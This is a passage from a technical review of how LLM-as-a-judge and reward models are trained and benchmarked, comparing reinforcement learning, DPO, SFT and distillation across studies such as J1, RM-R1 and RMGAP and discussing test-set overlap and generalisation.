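Most of these benchmarks treat one response as better for everyone. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the best response depends on what the user wants. Language models answered each of 1,097 questions in four styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read the four answers and wrote a request to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request was for a precise definition for legal documents, and another was for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each request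 has two paraphrases, to test whether rewording it changes the ranking. Language models reviewed the material, and people inspected a random 20% of it.

Each of the four answers is the right choice for exactly one of the four requests, so a general preference for long or formal answers does not help. A reward model that ranked the answers in the same order for every request would pick the right one in exactly a quarter of cases and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. A model can average above these levels only if its rankings depend on the request.

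Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting a language model once for each method used to get scores from it. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model that ranked all four answers in one output, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%. The scalar model scored 49.16%.

The scalar model ranked the right answer above all three alternatives 49% of the time. If its pairwise errors were independent, this figure would be its pairwise accuracy cubed, 0.6997³, or about 34%. The observed figure is higher because the errors cluster. When the model ranks the right answer below one alternative, it tends to rank it below others too. Pairwise accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine best-of-four accuracy.

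The two leading models differed most in consistency. The scalar model ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings of a request 57.95% of the time, compared with 16.34% for Qwen3-235B. Scalar models as a group had the best balance of accuracy and consistency. Consistency alone does not show that a model judges well, since a model that ignored every request would score 100%. Two models trained with DPO reached 56% and 59% consistency, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%. The measure is also strict for judges that write a full ranking, because it counts a swap between third and fourth place as a failure. Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before showing them to these judges, so order effects may add to the effect of rewording.

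Measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring method. Qwen2.5-7B had 66.8% pairwise accuracy when the score was its probability of answering "yes" if asked whether a response was good, but 43.8% when it wrote a whole number from 1 to 10. The second figure is below chance because a ten-point scale produces many ties, which the benchmark counts as errors.

Of these benchmarks, RMGAP tests different preferences most directly, but it covers only style, and language models wrote both the requests and the answers. None of the generative models in Zhou and Li's test was trained to judge with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether that training helps judges adapt to changing preferences.

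### What "held-out" can leave out

Researchers usually call a benchmark held-out if its pairs are not in the training data. A judge can still have an advantage on such a benchmark.

**Familiar questions.** A test question may have appeared in training with different responses, which can raise a judge's score. One of Singh and colleagues' judges, built on Mistral-24B, scored 81.3% on new responses to its training questions but 71.1% on unseen questions from the same collection. Before training it had scored about 38% on both sets, so the familiar questions weren't easier. On average, their 18 mathematics judges were 4.9 points more accurate on familiar questions than on unseen ones, compared with 0.3 points for the untrained models. Researchers therefore have to remove prompts shared with the test set from the training data, as well as duplicate pairs.

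Even when every prompt in a benchmark is new, the benchmark and the training set may draw on the same collection. MATH, which supplied some of J1's training prompts, is also one of the five tests in PPE Correctness. Training raised the 70B judge's accuracy by 12.9 points on the MATH pairs and by 4.7 to 6.9 points on the other four tests. Excluding the MATH pairs from the benchmark lowers its average gain from 7.2 to 5.8 points. The 8B judge, however, improved less on MATH (7.1 points) than on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions (9.3 points).

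Most of RewardBench 2's prompts come from WildChat, as do most of J1's training prompts. Malik and colleagues used unreleased conversations, so the same prompts are unlikely to appear in both, but the benchmark would still mostly test J1 on new prompts from a familiar source. Malik and colleagues also checked their prompts against 20 common tests of language models, but that check does not cover the data that developers use to train reward models.

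Benchmarks also overlap with one another. RewardBench and RMGAP both use coding problems from HumanEval and safety prompts from XSTest, so good results on both are weaker evidence of broad ability than good results on two unrelated benchmarks would be.

Training produces many versions of a judge, and researchers have to pick one. Whitehouse and colleagues chose the final version of J1 by its accuracy on RewardBench, which is also one of the benchmarks in their results. This favours versions that scored well by chance on RewardBench's particular pairs.

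This advantage can be estimated. Given J1-8B's accuracy in each section of RewardBench, the random choice of test pairs gives its overall score a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the errors of ten equally good versions were independent, the best version would score about one point too high. Versions from one training run make many of the same errors, so the real advantage is probably smaller. It cannot explain J1-8B's improvement from 69.5% to 85.7%, but it could easily decide a comparison between two judges half a point apart.

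**Developing on part of a benchmark.** *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives a judge written evaluation skills. It develops them on 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains and tests them on the other 1,263 cases. The test cases come from the same domains and construction process as the development cases, so any gain on them is in-distribution. Only 60 test cases cover precise instructions, so each is worth 1.7 points of that domain's score. The evaluation leaves out the Ties domain, so its averages are not comparable with published scores for the whole benchmark.

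Finally, prompts may not stay unseen once they are published. Developers may add a popular benchmark to later training data, deliberately or by accident, so a 2026 model's score on a 2025 benchmark needs a new check for overlap with that model's training data.

### Comparing two gains

Suppose that researchers train a judge in two ways and test it on familiar and unfamiliar pairs:

| | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs | Drop |
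|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Method A | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| Method B | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

Method A has higher accuracy than Method B on unfamiliar pairs, but only half of its improvement transferred to them. It gained 12 points on familiar pairs and six on unfamiliar ones, while Method B gained five on both. Readers couldn't see this difference if a paper reported only accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

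In symbols, let G_in be the gain on familiar material and G_out the gain on unfamiliar material. Then

$$\text{drop after training} = \text{drop before training} + (G_{\text{in}} - G_{\text{out}}).$$

Training reduces the drop only if G_out is larger than G_in. This comparison becomes unreliable when accuracy is already high. A judge that scores 95% on familiar pairs can gain at most five points there, so almost any method will seem to transfer well. A five-point gain also removes half of the errors when it starts from 90%, but only an eighth when it starts from 60%. Researchers should therefore report the accuracies as well as the gains.

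Many papers don't report the results needed to calculate how much of a reward model's improvement transfers. J1's benchmark tables, for example, don't include results on new pairs built in the same way as the training data.

### The shelf life of a trained judge

Singh and colleagues published enough scores to compare the gains. They took their mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection and sampled 20 responses to each one from each of several language models. They then paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model. This produced two training sets of 70,000 pairs covering the same questions, one with responses from the weak group of models and the other with responses from the strong group.

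Three models were each trained on each training set in three ways (SFT, DPO or both), giving nine judges per set. GPT-4o supplied the written reasoning for training. Each test set had 2,500 pairs of responses, and a judge was counted as correct on a pair only if it picked the better response in both orders.

On new questions, the nine judges trained on weak models' responses scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower when they judged strong models' responses. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training does not prepare judges for newer models. But the untrained models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong responses. Training hardly changed the average drop, which was 3.5 points before it and 3.6 after.

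The average gains over the untrained models, calculated from the published scores, are as follows:

| Training responses | Gain on weak models' responses | Gain on strong models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| From weak models | 19.4 points | 19.3 points |
| From strong models | 18.3 points | 23.3 points |

Judges trained on weak models' responses improved as much on strong models' responses as on weak ones. Their lower accuracy on strong responses is therefore mostly because those pairs were already harder to judge before training. Judges trained on strong responses transferred less well, gaining five points less on weak responses than on strong ones.

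The columns instead show what a developer would gain by changing the training data. Training on strong responses rather than weak ones raised accuracy by four points when judging strong models and lowered it by only about one point when judging weak models. Singh and colleagues' advice to retrain judges on newer models' responses is therefore sound, even though the fall in raw accuracy exaggerates how badly the older judges transfer.

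Their results on MMLU-Pro, where they trained two of the three models, show a similar pattern. Training on weak responses brought gains of 13.4 points on weak responses and 13.8 on strong ones. Training on strong responses brought gains of 14.2 points on weak responses and 16.5 on strong ones.

The researchers also tried updating the three mathematics judges trained with DPO on weak responses by training them further on strong ones. The Llama judge improved from 33.9% to 37.2% on strong responses, but the other two changed by less than a point. All three remained about four points below judges trained on strong responses from the start. The paper describes this gap as close to zero for two of the judges, but its table of raw scores doesn't support that.

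New questions had a clearer effect than new responses. A judge can therefore transfer well to a newer model's responses but still depend on having seen the question.

These judges were trained with SFT and DPO on a fixed set of GPT-4o outputs, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning. Repeating the experiment with GRPO, using the same untrained models as the baseline, would show whether gains from GRPO transfer more fully to new questions and newer responses than gains from SFT and DPO.

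## Reinforcement learning compared with other training on the same data

Published comparisons of training methods often vary more than the method. Either the judge trained without reinforcement learning writes no reasoning, or one of the two judges also learns from text written by a stronger model.

### An early result with DPO

Reasoning judges already did well on unfamiliar material before GRPO became the usual way to train them. In October 2024, Mahan, Van Phung and colleagues reported in *Generative Reward Models* that their judge was about as accurate as scalar models on material like its training data, and much more accurate on other material. They trained it through iterative self-training with DPO, in which the judge learns from its own assessments.

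DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs, making the better output more probable relative to the worse one. For a judge, both outputs are assessments of the same two responses. One assessment, j⁺, reaches the right verdict and the other, j⁻, reaches the wrong one. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

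This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, except that an output's "score" is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. At the start both outputs' ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. The loss falls as the correct assessment becomes more probable relative to the incorrect one.

DPO usually works offline, training the judge on a fixed set of outputs that researchers collect beforehand. GRPO works online. The judge writes new outputs throughout training, so the rewards apply to the mistakes it currently makes. Running DPO in several rounds, with new outputs for each, falls between the two.

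Mahan and colleagues compared their judge with scalar models, so their result combines the effects of written reasoning and the training method. It still shows that a judge can far outperform scalar models on unfamiliar material without GRPO training.

### J1 and EvalPlanner

EvalPlanner, an earlier reasoning judge, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs as J1, but with two rounds of DPO. Whitehouse and colleagues reused its data partly to measure what online reinforcement learning adds. They list offline versus online training among their ablations, but their evidence is this comparison between EvalPlanner and J1, and they did not train J1 itself with DPO.

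The table gives accuracy in per cent. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval require the right verdict in both response orders, and the other tests use one order.

| | Untrained 8B | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Untrained 70B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
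| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

At 70B, J1 leads on five of the six tests, by 0.6 to 3.9 points, and trails by 0.5 points on RewardBench. At 8B it leads on all six, by 2.7 to 11.8 points.

Most of the 70B gaps are small given the number of test pairs. The 3.4-point lead on JudgeBench is 12 of 350 pairs, and its standard error would be about 3.7 points if the two judges' errors were independent. On the 12,700 pairs of PPE Correctness, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, so the 2.7-point lead there is much harder to explain by chance. The judges probably make many of the same errors, which would make the true standard errors smaller. At 8B, the 11.8-point lead on JudgeBench is also well beyond sampling error.

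On PPE Correctness, J1's lead at 70B is 4.3 points on the MATH pairs and averages 2.2 points on the other four tests, which cover broad knowledge, graduate-level science, programming and precise instructions. The lead is 0.6 points on the knowledge test and 3.8 on programming. At 8B, it is 11.0 points on MATH and averages 5.2 on the other four. The overlap between MATH and the training prompts may therefore explain part of the lead, but not all of it.

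Compared with the untrained Llama model, the 8B EvalPlanner judge gained 13.5 points on RewardBench but lost 1.7 on PPE Correctness and 2.1 on JudgeBench. The 8B J1 judge gained 16.2, 4.5 and 9.7 points on the same benchmarks. This fits the claim that gains from GRPO carry over to more kinds of material. However, all three benchmarks are new to both judges, so the difference may come from how hard the benchmarks are rather than from transfer.

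EvalPlanner and J1 differ in their prompts as well as their training algorithms, but the prompts don't explain the gap in their scores. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 8B J1 with a plan-and-execute prompt modelled on EvalPlanner's, it still beat EvalPlanner on all six tests, by 2.8 to 14.1 points.

The other ablations show roughly how much the result depends on the exact recipe. Whitehouse and colleagues trained seven more variants of the 8B judge, changing the rewards, the prompt, the form of the verdict, the KL penalty or the amount of random exploration. All eight versions, including the main one, beat EvalPlanner on every test except FollowBenchEval, where three fell behind. This makes a lucky J1 run an unlikely explanation, though it isn't the same as repeating both training methods with different random seeds.

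J1 also differs from EvalPlanner in training on both orders of each response pair. When trained on one random order per pair, the 8B J1 judge still beat EvalPlanner, by 5.3 points on PPE Correctness and 6.4 on JudgeBench. So training on both orders explains about half of J1's lead on JudgeBench but little of its lead on PPE Correctness.

J1's advantage over EvalPlanner also depends on how correct judgements are counted. On PPE Correctness, the 8B judges are 6.2 points apart when each pair of responses appears in one order. The gap falls to 1.8 points when a judge has to be right in both orders, because EvalPlanner changes its verdict less often when the order is swapped (25.7% of cases, against 36.8% for J1). Adding J1's consistency reward widens the gap to 6.6 points, but that changes the reward as well as the algorithm.

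A judge can also do well on some of these tests without any training on judging pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On PPE Correctness, the 8B version scored 58.4% and the 70B version 71.1%, ahead of EvalPlanner at both sizes and within two points of J1. J1 70B scored much higher than the distilled 70B model on JudgeBench (60.0% to 46.0%) and FollowBenchEval (69.3% to 54.6%). General training in reasoning may therefore teach a judge much of what it needs to recognise a correct answer, but less of what it needs to judge the harder pairs in JudgeBench or check whether a response meets every constraint in a prompt.

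### RM-R1 with and without distillation

Chen and colleagues tested distillation and reinforcement learning separately and together, starting from Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B. Their results on RewardBench form a two-by-two comparison:

| | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reinforcement learning** | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| **With reinforcement learning** | 90.8% | 91.4% |

Distillation alone adds 3.2 points, reinforcement learning alone adds 5.0, and the two together add 5.6, so the judge must learn much of the same thing from both, as far as this benchmark can measure.

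Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. With the plain prompt used in their comparison, the judge scores 89.5%, 1.9 points below the full RM-R1. RM-R1's more detailed prompt accounts for 1.3 of those points and distillation for the other 0.6.

Even those 0.6 points depend on how RewardBench averages its four categories, which have equal weight although chat has 358 pairs and reasoning has 1,431. With distillation, chat accuracy rises from 92.3% to 95.3%, or about 11 more correct pairs, while reasoning accuracy falls from 96.3% to 95.2%, or about 16 fewer. The other two categories together add about four correct pairs, so the judges with and without distillation get almost the same number of pairs right overall. The fall in reasoning accuracy also contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that distillation helps "across all axes".

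Distillation may still matter more for smaller models. Chen and colleagues say that weaker models often fail to find good rubrics for chat tasks through reinforcement learning alone. Their evidence includes the 14B judge trained without a warm start, whose reward collapsed near the end of training. They don't give benchmark scores for smaller judges trained only by reinforcement learning, or RM-Bench and RMB scores for the 32B judge trained that way, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning alone falls short on those tests.

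In another experiment, they continue training the distilled 32B judge on the full dataset in two ways. One version learns by SFT to output the correct verdict directly. The other learns by reinforcement learning and still writes its reasoning.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Followed by SFT on verdicts | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
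| Followed by reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

The two judges score almost the same on RewardBench but differ by 7.6 points on RMB, where SFT lowers the score by 6.6 points and reinforcement learning raises it by 1.0.

Most of that difference probably comes from the written reasoning. Two judges learned from the same 9,000 examples without reinforcement learning. The one trained only on verdicts scored 66.9% on RMB, and the one trained with reasoning scored 72.0%. A judge trained only on verdicts for the full dataset, without distillation, scored 65.9%. All three verdict-only judges scored between 65% and 67%, while both reasoning judges scored 72% or 73%.

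The reinforcement-learning stage raises the score on RMB from 72.0% to 73.0%, on RewardBench by 2.4 points and on RM-Bench by 2.8, but it also uses about 64,000 further training pairs. Distillation on reasoning for all of these pairs would show whether the gains require reinforcement learning or just more data, but it would be expensive because a stronger model would have to write the reasoning for every pair.

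### JudgeLRM and the limits of the label

Reinforcement learning should help most where judging requires reasoning, and an early argument for it was based on this idea. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), Nuo Chen and colleagues found that SFT improved judges least on tasks where many examples required reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to train a family of judges, also called JudgeLRM.

The finding gives a reason to look for a better method on these tasks, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is that method. Performance on tasks that demand reasoning may be hard to improve with any kind of training. A stronger test would compare the gains from both methods on each task, using the same pairs.

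JudgeLRM did poorly in later tests. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the 7B JudgeLRM with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model without judge training. JudgeLRM scored lower on JudgeBench (55.8% against 57.7%), RewardBench (76.3% against 78.8%) and PPE (37.8% against 38.1%), and higher only on RM-Bench (66.5% against 65.7%). In tests by Chen and colleagues, JudgeLRM averaged 64.3% over three benchmarks, against 73.9% for the 7B RM-R1 trained from an Instruct model. Both judges were trained with reinforcement learning, so the choice of data, prompt and warm start evidently matters a lot.

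Qian and colleagues' own judge has the opposite problem, because its results are strong but provide little evidence about the training method. They had a panel of language models discuss pairs of responses, and kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the correct verdict. They trained Qwen3-14B to generate such discussions by itself, then applied reinforcement learning with four separate rewards. The judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench and 91.3% on RewardBench, ahead of specialised judges with 70 billion parameters. But those judges come from older model families, and the main comparison does not include Qwen3-14B without judge training. Some or all of the lead could therefore come from the newer starting model.

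### From single images to pairs

The clearest contrast between familiar and unfamiliar material comes from judges that assess images. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that accepts images and text, on six datasets of yes-or-no questions about single images, such as whether the image matches a description, contains harmful content or looks natural.

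The researchers trained one judge by SFT and another by GRPO on the same combined data. The GRPO judge wrote its reasoning first, and its reward was one point for the correct answer plus one for the correct format. They then tested both judges on MJ-Bench, a separate dataset in which a judge chooses the better of two images. Training had covered the subjects, text-image matching and safety, but not the pairwise format.

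The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the two possible answers. A judge that always gives the same answer therefore scores badly, even if that answer is usually right.

| | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single-image tasks, average | 67.3 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Two images: text-image matching | 59.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
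| Two images: safety | 73.1 | 49.4 | 82.2 |

On the familiar tasks, both methods add about 12.5 points. On the new format, reinforcement learning adds 1.2 points for matching and 9.2 for safety, whereas SFT lowers the scores by 3.6 and 23.7. The advantage of reinforcement learning here is therefore specific to unfamiliar material.

The contrast is sharpest on safety because the ranking of the two judges reverses between single images and pairs. On single images from UnsafeBench, the SFT judge scored 89.5 and the reinforcement-learning judge 85.2. On pairs of images, the reinforcement-learning judge did better, and the SFT judge scored 49.4, about what random guessing would give if the better image appeared equally often in each position.

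Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the judge the underlying criteria, while SFT made its judgements dependent on the single-image format. The scores support the claim about SFT better than the claim about reinforcement learning. A judge that has learned to answer every prompt with "yes" or "no" may lose the ability to choose between two images while still recognising a harmful one. If so, adding a few pairwise examples to the SFT data might restore much of its accuracy. The small gain in text-image matching also suggests that what the judge trained with reinforcement learning learned about that criterion transferred only slightly.

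Wu and colleagues' SFT objective trains the model to reproduce human labels, apparently without written reasoning. The experiment therefore compares SFT without reasoning to reinforcement learning that includes it. An SFT judge trained on worked explanations might have performed better on the new format.

When the researchers trained a separate judge for each of the six tasks, reinforcement learning beat SFT on five of them, by as much as 4.6 points. When they trained on all six datasets together, the average difference almost disappeared. A comparison using only separate judges would have made reinforcement learning look better even on familiar tasks.

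### Biomedical judges

Reinforcement learning can also make a judge worse. *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biomedical tasks: the original model, one trained with SFT, one trained with reinforcement learning, and one trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

The researchers built about 27,000 training pairs from existing datasets by introducing errors into answers. In clinical calculations, they changed one input value. In one pair, a patient's adjusted body weight is 52.35 kg in the better answer and 52.7 kg in the worse one. In other tasks, they swapped options in multiple-choice answers, or added and removed terms from lists of a clinical trial's patients, treatments and outcomes.

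For SFT, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote assessments of these pairs, and the researchers kept about 48,000 that agreed with the labels and followed the required format. For reinforcement learning, they used J1's recipe for 8B models.

The test set had about 3,000 held-out pairs from the same five tasks, so it measures in-distribution accuracy. Each judge assessed every pair three times, and the majority verdict counted. The combined training gave the best average, 81%. It raised accuracy from 75% to 84% on the calculations and the trial lists, but added only about two points on the multiple-choice tasks. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored six points below the untrained model.

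Unreadable outputs can't explain all of that loss. On average, they made up at most 3.6% of the outputs of the judge trained with reinforcement learning alone, and 1.6% with the combined training. The combined judge was also more stable than the untrained model. It judged 5% of pairs correctly in some but not all of three attempts, compared with 8% for the untrained model.

The researchers conclude that a biomedical judge needs some training in the domain before reinforcement learning. This is surprising because in J1 the same 8B model, trained with nearly the same recipe, improved on all six benchmarks without any distillation. The type of answer pair may explain the difference. In the study's example of a trial list, the better answer scores 0.26 and the worse one 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores differ because one answer calls a device "Turbuhaler", exactly as the reference list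 does, and the other calls it "Turbuhaler device".

A judge cannot use medical reasoning to work out which of those two phrases the reference list contains. When it guesses on such pairs, its rewards depend little on how well it reasoned, and GRPO may strengthen habits that happened to coincide with the right verdict. Claude's assessments can provide a better start because the researchers kept only those that agreed with the labels. This explanation is untested, and it applies less well to the calculations, where a judge can find the error by checking the patient's weight.

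The training setup is another possible reason. De Oliveira and colleagues used LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They also report results for only one base model, leaving out their attempts with Qwen models because too many outputs were badly formatted. One failed run on one model cannot establish that reinforcement learning needs a warm start in biomedicine, but it shows that J1's recipe doesn't work everywhere without changes.

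### What changes besides the training method

The next table lists each comparison with the differences that remain between its two judges.

| Comparison | Test material | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| J1 and EvalPlanner (GRPO against DPO) | Mostly new sources | Prompt, order of responses in training, possibly the exact starting model |
| RM-R1 before and after reinforcement learning | New pairs in broadly familiar domains | About 64,000 more training pairs |
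| RM-R1 with reinforcement learning or SFT after distillation | New pairs in broadly familiar domains | Only the reinforcement-learning judge writes its reasoning |
| RM-R1 with and without distillation before reinforcement learning | New pairs in familiar domains | About 8,700 examples from stronger models, and a format reward in the version without distillation |
| Image judges (GRPO against SFT) | New judging format | Apparently only the GRPO judge writes its reasoning |
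| Biomedical judges with reinforcement learning or SFT alone | Same five tasks | Text from Claude Opus 4.6, and single-response examples in the SFT data |
| Biomedical judges with SFT, before and after reinforcement learning | Same five tasks | A second round of training on the same pairs |

The comparison of J1 with EvalPlanner comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method on unfamiliar material. Both judges train on the same pairs and reason in writing, and the ablations make the prompt an unlikely cause of the difference. Whitehouse and colleagues don't state exactly which Llama versions EvalPlanner started from, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. The result favours online training over two rounds of offline DPO, clearly at 8B and by a small margin at 70B. DPO also learns from correct and incorrect outputs, so this comparison can't show whether reinforcement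 learning generalises better than SFT.

The comparisons with SFT test different things. In those for the image judges and for RM-R1 after distillation, the judge trained with reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning and the SFT judge does not. These results are good reasons to prefer a reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning to one trained only to output labels, especially if the judging format may change. They don't show that SFT on good reasoning would fail in the same way.

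In the biomedical study, both the SFT judge and the combined judge learned reasoning from Claude's text, so the improvement from the second stage is better evidence that reinforcement learning itself helps. But the test pairs come from the same tasks as the training pairs, so the study doesn't show how well the judges would handle other tasks.

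## Explanations for why it might generalise better

If reinforcement learning does make judges better on unfamiliar material, developers need to know why before they can get the same benefit with less compute. If written reasoning is responsible, for example, distillation might be enough. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the judge learns from its own text instead of a teacher's, it stays closer to the model it started from, it reasons before giving a verdict, and it outputs text instead of a number. Several could be true at once. Much of the evidence comes from models that solve problems instead of judging answers, so any conclusion about judges has to be inferred from it.

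### Learning from its own text

SFT and reinforcement learning differ in who writes the training text. If π_T is the stronger model that supplies examples and π_θ is the judge, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\pi_T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(j\mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,j)\,\log \pi_\theta(j\mid x)\big],$$

where A is the advantage. SFT raises the probability of every token the teacher wrote. Suppose that the teacher's assessment of the Schrödinger's cat answers is 300 tokens long and opens with the history of the thought experiment. Perhaps ten of those tokens settle whether the cat illustrates superposition or entanglement. The judge can lower its loss a good deal just by learning to sound like the teacher. In reinforcement learning it writes in its own words, and the update favours whichever outputs reach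 the right verdict. On this account, a distilled judge should fail when the task no longer resembles the teacher's examples, and a judge that learns from its own successes should hold up better.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but the test requires relative ones such as "slightly left".

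Both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| | Starting checkpoint | After further SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
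| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

A score of 1.3% is well below chance, so the SFT model was probably still answering with compass directions. The image judges trained by SFT, which could no longer compare two images, may have failed in the same way.

Chu and colleagues also changed only the images, keeping the answer format the same. After training on black cards, reinforcement learning raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. But SFT had also failed to match reinforcement learning on the training task, even after ten more attempts with different settings, so its low score on red cards isn't purely a failure to transfer. On routes in new cities, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. These percentages would fit 3, 14 and 2 successes on 18 routes, in which case SFT succeeded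 on only one fewer route than the model did before training.

The contrast in the paper's title is sharper than its results support. The starting checkpoint had already been through some SFT and still scored 80.8% with relative directions, so continuing SFT for too long caused the damage. Reinforcement learning also needed some initial SFT. Without it, every run on the card game failed because the base model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. When reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it could not restore accuracy under the new rule.

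The tasks also differ from judging because the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program, while a judge trained with GRPO gets one attempt and no feedback. With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning added 5.99 points under the new card rule when the model had up to ten attempts, but only 0.48 points when it had one.

Later work on problem-solving shows a similar contrast. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which solves 71.6% of MATH500, a set of competition problems. SFT on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions lowered this to 65.8%, and SFT on 5,000 chat conversations lowered it to 46.2%. All eight reinforcement-learning runs, including one that used only chat prompts, raised it to between 77.6% and 81.0%. However, the two methods used different data, and on the harder AIME exams SFT on mathematics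 raised the score from 7.7% to 14.8%, slightly more than any of the reinforcement-learning runs did.

Imitation can also limit a model to its teacher's accuracy. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) trained a value model, which reads a partly finished solution and estimates the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. The model reasons in writing before giving its estimate, a skill it learned from GPT-5 through SFT. After SFT, its mean squared error was 0.137, close to GPT-5's 0.129. With less information in the prompt, both had an error of 0.164. Reinforcement learning on the policy's actual results cut the error to 0.051. Judges are less limited in this way, because researchers can use the labels to discard or correct the teacher's wrong verdicts before distillation.

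Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in a second respect, since it also learns from failed outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the two differences by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions in four ways:

| | Correct outputs only | Correct and incorrect outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own outputs | Simplified reinforcement learning | GRPO |
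| Outputs from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, an offline preference method |

The simplified method amounts to repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO, and both preserved more of the model's other abilities than SFT did at the same accuracy in chemistry. SimPO behaved like SFT. The difference in this experiment therefore came from the source of the training text rather than from learning from failures.

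Another result from Shenfeld and colleagues complicates this explanation. They used SFT to train a model on text from a second model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the first model kept its other abilities as well as the second had. So a model doesn't have to write its own training text, as long as training on that text keeps it close to the original model.

### Staying close to the starting model

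A general-purpose language model can already judge many kinds of response before anyone trains it to. Training it on a narrow set of pairs can damage that ability, an effect researchers call forgetting. If reinforcement learning changes the model less, the model should keep more of its ability to judge unfamiliar material.

Shenfeld and colleagues measure the change by the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π_θ, averaged over prompts from the new task τ:

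$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose, but with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they fell, most sharply after training on mathematics. They added no penalty for moving away from the original model, so the difference came from the training methods.

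To study the cause in detail, they took a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many perfect solutions at different distances from the original network. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. Lambert cites the 96% figure in his textbook, but that figure is for the small network.

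In one experiment, SFT on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning protects old abilities only because it tends to find a solution close to the original network.

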